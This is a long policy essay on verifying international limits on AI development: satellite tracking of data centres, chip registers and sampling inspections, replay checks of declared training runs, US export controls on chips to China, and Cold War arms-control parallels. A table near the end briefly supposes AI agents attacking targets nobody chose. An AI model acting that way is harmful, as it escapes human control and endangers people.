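Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how a research organisation tracks AI data centres without spies or satellites of its own. Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and existing databases, then buy satellite photographs of the area. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling units with rows of fans, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

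The size of a site can also be estimated from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At one building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. About 80% of their power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But they once put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, because they had misidentified its type of cooling.

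A site that draws several hundred megawatts is nearly impossible to hide from satellites. The largest sites take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a rival has many months to notice the construction. The evidence is patchier at 40 MW, and a 4 MW site could pass for a small factory. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss sites below 100 MW, and that a standard Amazon building with no obvious fans outside can hold tens of thousands of chips.

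Power records help detect projects in the middle of this range. American developers usually need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and grid operators sometimes announce large new customers. But a government that wanted to hide a data centre could keep such documents secret. Chip purchases can also help detect smaller projects, since even 2,900 advanced chips cost $87 million, an order large enough that the seller should remember it.

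As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. An intelligence agency could presumably do better, because it has sharper images and can intercept communications. But most of the companies in the database were not hiding their sites, and several boasted about them. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, treats satellite images as one method among several, which seems right.

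Sites become harder to find every year because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If a dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP today and a hundredth of that in two years, the site needed to produce it shrinks from 400 MW to 4 MW. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to gain time to build defences, much as Sastry and colleagues see compute controls.

### Counting the chips

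Most later work on verifying AI training builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. The paper proposes that governments track every advanced chip from the factory onwards, in effect keeping a register of serial numbers and owners. Inspectors would then choose serial numbers at random and ask the owners to produce those chips. An owner who had secretly sold or moved many chips would eventually be asked for one they could not produce.

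Baker describes how inspectors could close the gaps left by this procedure, mostly with methods borrowed from nuclear inspections. They could monitor the exits of chip factories for undeclared shipments, watch the doors of a data centre during a visit so that nobody moves chips between rooms, and be present when an owner destroys old chips.

Inspectors do not need to see every chip. If a share q of all chips would reveal a violation, and inspectors want a probability p of picking at least one of them, they have to examine

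n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

chips. Take a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP that the developer spreads over a whole year to keep the number of chips down. Shavit makes the cautious assumption that chips run at full speed, so about 3,200 of them are enough. If the world has 10 million chips and each guilty one has a 95% chance of containing evidence, q is 0.03%. For a 90% chance of catching the developer, inspectors must examine about 7,600 chips that year. For a run of 10^25 FLOP they must examine about 76,000.

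Faster chips make inspection harder because the developer needs fewer of them. Shavit assumes chips three times as fast and estimates that a run of about 10^25 FLOP would require 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

This comparison is probably out of date. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the world's stock of chips, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, so ten million is likely too low now. The calculation also applies only to catching runs of at least twice the legal limit, because evidence from the first half of such a run, which is permitted, does not show a violation. And in 2023 owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and governments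 might never locate some of them.

Chips could also help verify their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 km away. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and answers from another machine.

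### Checking a declared training run

A register shows who has the chips, but not what they are doing. Shavit's answer is to have the chips keep a record that the developer cannot rewrite later. For a run that a developer has declared, the check would go roughly like this:

1. The developer declares the run and the serial numbers of the chips it will use.
2. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's built-in software copies the piece of the model in its memory. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the copy, and stores it where the developer cannot change it.
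3. The developer keeps a transcript of the run: the training data, the settings, and sets of weights saved along the way.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
5. Inspectors choose some stretches of the transcript and repeat them. They load one saved set of weights, train on the declared data, and see whether they arrive at the next saved set.
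6. If the transcript holds up, inspectors compare it with the rules. They can add up the FLOP, search the data for forbidden material or test the finished model.

Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors repeat a sample of it. If a developer has falsified a tenth of the stretches, inspectors who repeat 30 at random have a 96% chance of picking at least one false one. If only one stretch in a hundred is false, the chance drops to 26%. The hashes are meant to make up for this, since the developer would have to invent a history that leads to exactly the weights the chips recorded.

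Two training runs with the same data and settings can end with slightly different weights because of small variations in hardware arithmetic. Inspectors therefore need a tolerance wide enough to pass honest developers but narrow enough to catch false records of a run. *OVIG* (2026) sets out a protocol that uses such a tolerance. The company doing the training commits to a record of the run before a random draw decides which parts a committee will replay, and the company is paid if every sampled part passes. The protocol is for customers who rent someone else's computers, and losing a fee would deter a state seeking a military advantage much less than it would deter a company.

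Similar methods exist for checking a model's answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme in which the operator commits to the model's weights and every intermediate value in a calculation. The checker then asks for a selection of those values, without repeating the whole calculation. The network's design is public, but the weights can stay secret.

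These checks can show that a developer declared a training run honestly, but not that it did nothing else. Shavit concedes that there is no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or, say, simulating the climate, and so expects that some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring at first. The guarantee would then cover only the chips whose owners agreed to monitoring.

Serving customers is the most natural cover for secret training because it keeps many chips busy at all hours. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out alternative standards for being confident that checks on this work would substantially slow training. One is to account for more than 95% of the computation. According to the post, no known prototype met any of these standards.

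At a large site such as Omaha, accounting for 95% of capacity would still leave the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s unaccounted for, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. A rule that bans any run of that size would need much tighter accounting than a rule meant to slow everyone down.

### Six ways to watch a data centre

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle work without the others, so a government that distrusts one can rely on the rest.

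One layer relies on features inside the chips, as Shavit's proposal does. A chip that runs only approved system software could sign a certificate for every job, which would give inspectors a clearer view than any other layer. The main weakness of this approach is security. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in the relevant technologies from Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips will be robust.

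Two more layers use separate devices that both sides have examined. Network taps copy some of the data passing between chips, and analysts check it against the declared work. Sensors take cruder measurements, such as electricity use. Inspectors repeat part of the declared work on a small trusted cluster, estimate how much power all of it should have used, and compare that estimate with the sensor readings. Both kinds of device could be fitted to existing chips, though the sensors can miss small jobs whose power use falls within their margin of error.

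The remaining three depend on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. Governments could start using them almost immediately. How well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large training run needs many skilled people, which helps inspectors, but a state can threaten its citizens to keep them quiet.

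A verification regime is only as effective as its weakest form of detection. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a rational violator would build a hidden data centre.

Much of the equipment for the chip and sensor layers does not exist yet or has never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but point out that access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre rely less on monitoring built into its chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, comparing an unapproved training run at a site with inspectors to an aeroplane trying to take off without the control tower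 noticing.

The nuclear comparison is persuasive for a training run that takes over a whole site for weeks, but less so for one that occupies a twentieth of a site for most of a year. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, which suggests the companies do not think these tools are ready.

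### Baker's case that the obstacles are familiar

Even good verification tools are useless if governments won't let anyone install them. Baker argues that governments objected to nuclear inspections over secrecy, cost and law, but accepted them anyway.

Secrecy looks like the worst problem, since a data centre may hold a company's most valuable software and a state's military plans, but states have accepted some scrutiny of their nuclear secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. States have also allowed inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuges. Baker thinks that if engineers can build checks that reveal only whether a chip complied, the remaining worry is about having outsiders in the building, which states have accepted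 before.

For cost, Baker offers three rough comparisons with the IAEA:

| | IAEA safeguards | AI chip inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 2,900 | 100 to 1,000 large data centres to cover, far fewer of them with the best AI chips |
| Items examined a year | about 140,000, plus 25,000 seals | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
| Lost production, as a share of the world economy | 0.002% | 0.006% |

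The range in the second row assumes an enormous stock of 2.5 billion chips, a violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year, and a 90% chance of detection. The 0.006% figure is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that AI chips make up the entire world economy and that examining one chip idles a hundred for a day. Baker concludes that inspections would cost less than the IAEA's or a "roughly similar" amount, which here means up to ten times as much. The estimate covers only inspections, not the cost of making chips with the necessary features or the computing time lost to running those features.

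Governments have no precedent for such inspections and often no legal power to order them. To overcome these legal barriers, Baker proposes starting small, as the IAEA did.

The figures are rough, but they would have to be very wrong for inspections to be unaffordable to an industry that spends billions of dollars on a single site. The argument is weaker on the two preparations that Baker called tall orders, which are affordable checks that don't reveal secrets and a limited inspection system to build on. Baker and colleagues later found that the chip features at the centre of the 2023 plan were probably too easy to defeat, and no international body yet inspects AI chips.

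Matching each obstacle to a nuclear agreement that overcame it is also a problem because different agreements overcame different obstacles, whereas an AI treaty could face all of them in the same negotiation.

### What an inspection gives away

Research on arms control gives less reason for optimism. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements on dual-use technology depend on how easily others can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely the technology is used. Light monitoring is enough when the uses look different, but when they look alike, inspectors need deep access, which states may tolerate at a few isolated plants. If the technology is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, deep access exposes too much, and agreement becomes very unlikely.

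AI chips seem to belong in that last group. Covering only the largest concentrations of chips, as Sastry and colleagues suggest, would reduce the number of sites to roughly the number in the nuclear case. But military and civilian computing would still look alike, and companies, banks and government departments run their software side by side at the largest sites.

The other theory explains why states refuse inspections even when they would like an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they reach no agreement.

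This trade-off is mild for finding data centres and counting chips. Satellite images already show where the biggest data centres are, and a chip count is far less valuable to a rival than a model's weights. The trade-off is severe for checking what the chips compute. The best answer so far is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result, which could be a single pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But those parties wanted the test to work, and the method depends on chip security, which has a mixed record.

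Daley thinks better technology may not settle whether large AI projects can be verified, and cites the nuclear test ban as an example. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every on-site inspection was also a chance to spy. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than a seismologist's calculation.

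Daley applies this to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size. More inspection exposes more secrets, but limiting inspection to protect them leaves more doubt about whether each country is complying. AI tools that help inspectors spot violations also help them deduce secrets they were not supposed to learn. Politicians who oppose the agreement can cite the remaining doubt to demand more access.

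Daley imagines a modest agreement that would let each side know what the other is training but set no limits. He expects it to appeal only to governments that doubt a small lead would last. A country that thinks it is about to win a permanent advantage has no reason to announce its progress, even if the monitoring protects its secrets well.

Negotiators reached the 1963 test ban treaty by leaving out underground tests, which they could not agree on how to verify. Washington and Beijing could similarly limit the chips at very large sites without restricting the computation. The result might resemble what followed the 1963 treaty, when both superpowers moved their testing underground and continued for more than 25 years.

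## The concentrated supply chain for AI chips

A limit on the chips at very large sites would be easier to enforce if few firms could supply those chips, and the optimists are right that few can. But the United States has so far used this concentration mainly to stay ahead of China rather than to agree on limits with it.

### From lithography machine to data centre

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

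A factory then builds billions of transistors on the wafer in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals etch the pattern into the material underneath. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The machine produces this light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and steers it with mirrors because glass lenses would absorb it. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. The mirrors come from Germany and much of the light source comes from California. The American parts help the US government claim a say in who may buy the machines.

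TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It earned about 70% of the world's foundry revenue in 2025 and made an even larger share of advanced AI chips. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines but make far fewer of these chips.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. In 2025, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made nearly all of this memory. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the market, and its competitors, including AMD, Google and Amazon, rely largely on the same foundry.

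| Step | Main firms | Share | Governments with authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | About half | Japan |
| EUV lithography | ASML | All sales | Netherlands, United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | About 70% of foundry revenue (2025) | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all (2025) | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia | More than half | United States |
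| Data centres | Many | No dominant firm | The host country, United States |

The United States appears in so many rows partly because of its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence for export to China.

### Why few suppliers help

An embargo fails if a single capable seller breaks it, so the number of manufacturers matters. Belfield counts one to three at many steps in the AI supply chain, against 6 to 59 for each dual-use nuclear item. If each manufacturer independently had a 95% chance of refusing a forbidden customer, the chance that all of them would refuse would be 86% with three manufacturers, 74% with six, and 5% with 59.

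Manufacturers do not decide independently whether to sell, since several may answer to the same government, but having few of them also makes it easier for governments to coordinate. Only ASML makes EUV lithography machines, so a buyer it refuses has no other supplier, whereas A. Q. Khan could buy centrifuge parts from one European workshop after another.

The steps also depend on one another, so a coalition can deny a country the best chips with firm control of only one step that nobody else can perform. To become independent, that country would have to replace every step it might lose. Suppliers also keep some control after a sale, because lithography machines need spare parts and regular service. The proposed MATCH Act in the US Congress would restrict ASML's ability to sell and service its older machines in China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control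 row* (2026).

The same article shows that relying on one supplier is a weakness because everything then depends on one government's politics. The Dutch trade minister went to Washington in June 2026 to lobby against the MATCH Act, which his government sees as an attack on its autonomy. A week earlier, the US commerce secretary had told ASML that he feared one of its top machines had ended up in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there.

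A few firms make AI chips, but thousands of companies buy, rent or resell them, and most evasion of the export controls has happened among these companies.

### What the United States lets China buy

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and has since both tightened and loosened the rules. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened them for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and slower chips, judging each licence application separately instead of refusing by default. JD Supra (2026) gives the ceiling as a total processing performance of 21,000, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

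The licences came with conditions, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists:

- Exports must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- Buyers must have export compliance procedures and screen their own customers.
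- A third party must test the chips in the United States.
- The chips pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff.

These conditions protect American supply, security and revenue, but none requires the buyer or the Chinese government to accept any limit on the models it trains.

Few chips arrived. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible in July. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reported that by November several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. By the arithmetic used earlier for hidden training runs, 10,000 H200s would need about 290 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, and all 600,000,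 if someone could connect them, would need less than five.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, which at $30,000 a chip would be 80,000 chips. Perhaps most of the stock did not yet count as sold, or the estimate is too high. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped the licensed shipments but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

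Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running all year at 40% of their top speed, 750 of these chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly what Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. A data centre just below the limit could therefore still host a run of that size in a year.

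National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts to serve Chinese customers on this scale. This is a significant change, since older controls mostly applied to the hardware itself, while this one applies to its use. The rule relies heavily on data centres to find out who really owns their customers and to keep honest records. One gap is that it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. Another is that its limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A company might therefore rent smaller amounts of computing power in several unconnected places, which would work well for serving customers but poorly for training one large model.

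The same rule formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had included a control on exporting certain model weights. Officials had never enforced it. Still, American law now applies to chips in foreign data centres but no longer has that specific control on model weights, which are much easier to move than chips.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Chip smuggling is hidden, so estimates of its scale are rough. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips were in one place, they could complete almost five simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 100 days, but smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers.

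The width of that range is a problem for the monitoring claim as well as the spread claim. With so few sellers, records of where chips go should be good, but an embargo gives buyers a reason to falsify them, through shell companies and resellers in third countries. BIS now requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it thinks the risk of diversion is unusually high there. If governments only tried to count chips, and not to deny them to China, Chinese buyers would have much less reason to hide their purchases.

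China's other way around the controls is to make its own chips. The leading Chinese foundry, SMIC, has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns with older equipment by exposing each layer several times. This is slow and ruins more of the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By comparison, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023.

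Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. It generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, which the government aimed to achieve by 2028. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to mass production, but the Chinese engineers could imitate a finished machine, and the project could hire former ASML engineers.

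According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Chinese chips dominated their home market by August 2026. Washington and Beijing were both keeping foreign chips out, so their dominance is weaker evidence of quality than it seems. Better evidence comes from Epoch AI's figures for two sites, which give Google's site in Omaha the computing speed of about 840 H100s per megawatt and Huawei's in Inner Mongolia about 480. If the Chinese site runs on Huawei's own chips, they do a little over half as much work with the same electricity. That is a real handicap, but a country with plenty of power stations can tolerate it.

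Export controls also don't affect the chips China already has. Chinese companies bought advanced chips freely until 2022, and for years afterwards Nvidia sold them slower versions designed to comply with the rules. All of these chips remain useful until they are too old to be worth the electricity to run them.

The best test of the controls is how far Chinese developers trail American ones. After almost four years of controls, Moonshot and Alibaba were about six months behind the leading American model, and DeepSeek was slightly further behind. Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation probably all helped, and without the controls these companies might have caught up. But so far the chokepoint has not kept China years behind. The controls may limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run more than they limit how good their best model is.

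### Leverage and its price

Washington can deny China chips without China's consent. This makes the chokepoint attractive but limits what it can achieve, because an agreement needs something that both sides prefer to having no agreement. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If the purpose is to stay ahead, China cannot get the restrictions lifted by behaving well, so it has no reason to offer limits on its own AI in return.

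Each refusal also helps Chinese chipmakers, because their customers cannot buy elsewhere. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that shutting American companies out of China would strengthen their Chinese competitors. His argument may still be right even though he had billions of dollars of sales at stake.

Events in 2026 were an ambiguous test of Huang's argument. When the United States offered the H200, Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, so selling chips did not stop the substitution either. China had also been subsidising its chip industry since long before 2022. A defender of the controls could conclude that China will build its own chips whatever Washington does, so Washington might as well keep the controls and delay it. Huang's side could answer that Beijing turned the chips down because it had learned from four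 years of changing rules not to rely on an American supplier. Both are probably right, since China already wanted independence before the controls, and the controls made it more urgent.

China has chokepoints of its own. It refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and made 94% of the strongest permanent magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in an opinion article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare-earth exports, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea and the United States suspended some of its own restrictions.

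The deal between the United States and China is the best evidence that chokepoints can lead to an agreement between rivals, since each government was able to hurt the other. But each gave up only some of the pressure it was putting on the other, and neither accepted limits on AI. To use chips to secure such limits, Washington would have to offer them in exchange before Chinese substitutes make them unnecessary.

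### How the nuclear suppliers included their rivals

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, included both sides of the Cold War from the start. The main exporters first met in London in 1975, the year after India's nuclear test, and the seven governments present were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Russia later took over the Soviet seat, China joined in 2004, and the group now has 48 member governments.

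Moscow took part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group because the group mainly targeted states without the bomb, and both superpowers wanted fewer new nuclear states. The rules also applied, at least on paper, to what a buyer did rather than whose side it was on. Since 1992 the members have generally required any state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material before they sell it reactors or fuel. A state that objects to this condition can later accept it and become a customer. Chip controls based on where a company is headquartered give a Chinese AI company no similar option, short of moving its headquarters.

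The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no inspectors or courts, decides by consensus, and relies on each member to enforce the rules at home. Members have bent those rules for friendly countries. Russia supplied fuel for an Indian power station in 2001 over the objections of most other members. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which had never joined the nonproliferation treaty. China went on building reactors in Pakistan, which it said were covered by an older contract. Still, the rival powers stayed in the group, and a country looking for enrichment equipment could not simply exploit their rivalry to get it.

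Chip controls have more in common with the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which the United States and its allies used from 1949 to 1994 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom did not require Soviet consent or produce any Soviet commitment. It slowed the Soviet Union down, though some technology occasionally got through. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union milling machines that American officials believed made Soviet submarines quieter.

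If Chinese firms become able to export good AI chips, the United States will lose much of its leverage over China but gain a new reason to bring it into a suppliers' group. The Soviet Union was worth inviting in 1975 because it could sell nuclear technology to others, so an embargo without it would have failed. A chip embargo on third countries would fail for the same reason if it left out a major Chinese exporter.

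### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, is the nearest thing to a suppliers' group for AI. By June 2026 it had about 20 members, including the EU, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and India, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Taiwan has guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers see it as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain, though the State Department has always described it as more about AI than chips.

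On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In the text released by the State Department and quoted in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories urge a joint response to economic coercion, interrupted supplies and government policies that distort markets. They also promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, defined broadly to include materials, software and knowledge as well as finished goods.

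A common effort against smuggling would fix a weakness in the controls, and Singapore and the Emirates are useful partners because many chips pass through them or run there. But the declaration is not yet much like the nuclear suppliers' rules, which include shared lists of goods and conditions of sale. Al Bayan expects the signatories to negotiate which technologies to protect and the terms for transferring them. The two most important suppliers are the Netherlands, home of the only maker of EUV machines, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, and neither is among the ten signatories.

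Four days after the signing, the United States applied its new chip rule to some of the signatories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that advanced chips now need a licence to go to Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American-owned or preapproved buyers. It adds that Israeli chip designers may face immediate disruption unless they already have American approval. This looks more like one government licensing its partners than ten governments licensing everyone else. The nuclear suppliers also restrict some of what they sell to one another, but they agree on the rules together.

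Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state who runs Pax Silica, does not present it as a way to limit AI either. When 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity in June, he said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", The National reports. He wants to protect the supply of chips to friendly countries so that they can build more AI faster.

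Beijing sees itself as the target, although the State Department says Pax Silica is not meant to isolate any country. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, when asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA's paraphrase. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI in Shenzhen.

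## Fear of catastrophe among those in charge

Chip controls have not led China to accept limits on its own AI, and no outside power can impose limits on either Beijing or Washington. Both governments would therefore need their own reason to accept limits, and those who argue that they will usually cite fear. If leaders believe that an unlimited race could end in disaster for them too, they may prefer a limit that also binds their rival. The standard example is from the Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders nearly went to war and then signed two agreements within a year.

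### From the Cuban crisis to the treaties

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the two governments bargained while their forces prepared for war. Both leaders discovered how little they controlled. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without asking Moscow, and the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove its missiles from Turkey.

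In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Less than seven weeks later, they and Britain signed the test ban. In 1967 the United States used the hotline to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow could have misread, according to The Watch. That year American and Soviet negotiators also submitted identical drafts of a nonproliferation treaty, which opened for signature in 1968.

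These agreements appealed to fearful leaders partly because they required few concessions. The hotline didn't affect either arsenal, the test ban let both sides keep testing underground, and the nonproliferation treaty placed most of its demands on countries that had no bomb. None of the three capped the number of warheads. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 3,300 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986, partly because Soviet leaders had concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that they must never again bargain from weakness. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, ten years after the crisis.

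The Cuban missile crisis was also not the only cause of the 1963 agreements. Test-ban talks had begun in 1958, when radioactive fallout was already alarming the public. The Stimson Center names other conditions that contributed to the American-Soviet agreements but are missing between the United States and China: improving relations, roughly equal arsenals, and a wish on both sides to slow military spending. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* cites the Cold War jibe that states can agree on arms control only when they get on too well to need it, but argues that seeking restraint can itself improve relations. That fits 1963 fairly well, since the hotline and the test ban came before détente.

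### Three different fears

People who hope fear will lead to an agreement on AI often mean different fears, and one of those fears makes an agreement less likely.

| Fear | In the nuclear age | With AI | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Fifteen or twenty countries with the bomb | Criminals or small states with stolen or published weights | Joint efforts to keep it from others |
| A rival's lead | The other superpower gains a decisive advantage | The other country builds superintelligence first | Racing |
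| Loss of control | An accidental launch, or a crisis that nobody can stop | AI agents attack targets that nobody chose | Shared warnings and limits |

Fear that nuclear weapons would spread led the superpowers to cooperate even while they were building up their own arsenals. In July 1963 Kennedy had his negotiator in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about joint action against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested a bomb the following year, but cooperation against proliferation continued, and the Quincy Institute credits it with improving nuclear security for decades. The same fear gives Washington and Beijing a reason to limit the spread of AI by protecting model weights. It gives them much less reason to stop training new models themselves, just as the nonproliferation treaty did not stop the superpowers from building new missiles.

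Another difficulty is that Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models, whereas neither superpower was giving its weapons away in 1968. But China's AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, warns that open models make misuse easier, so Beijing may come to see publication as a danger to itself.

Fear of a rival's lead is the most familiar of the three in Washington. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first reaches roughly human-level general AI will win a lasting strategic advantage. According to an analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, China gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. Someone who believes this will suspect that a proposal for mutual restraint may be a trick.

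Only fear of losing control gives the leaders a reason to limit themselves, and it may not be enough. Suppose two countries are racing, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would ruin both. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If one country stops alone, it gives up the lead, and the chance falls only to 10%. If both stop, it falls to zero. An agreement to stop therefore removes about twice as much danger as stopping alone, but only if each country trusts the other to keep it.

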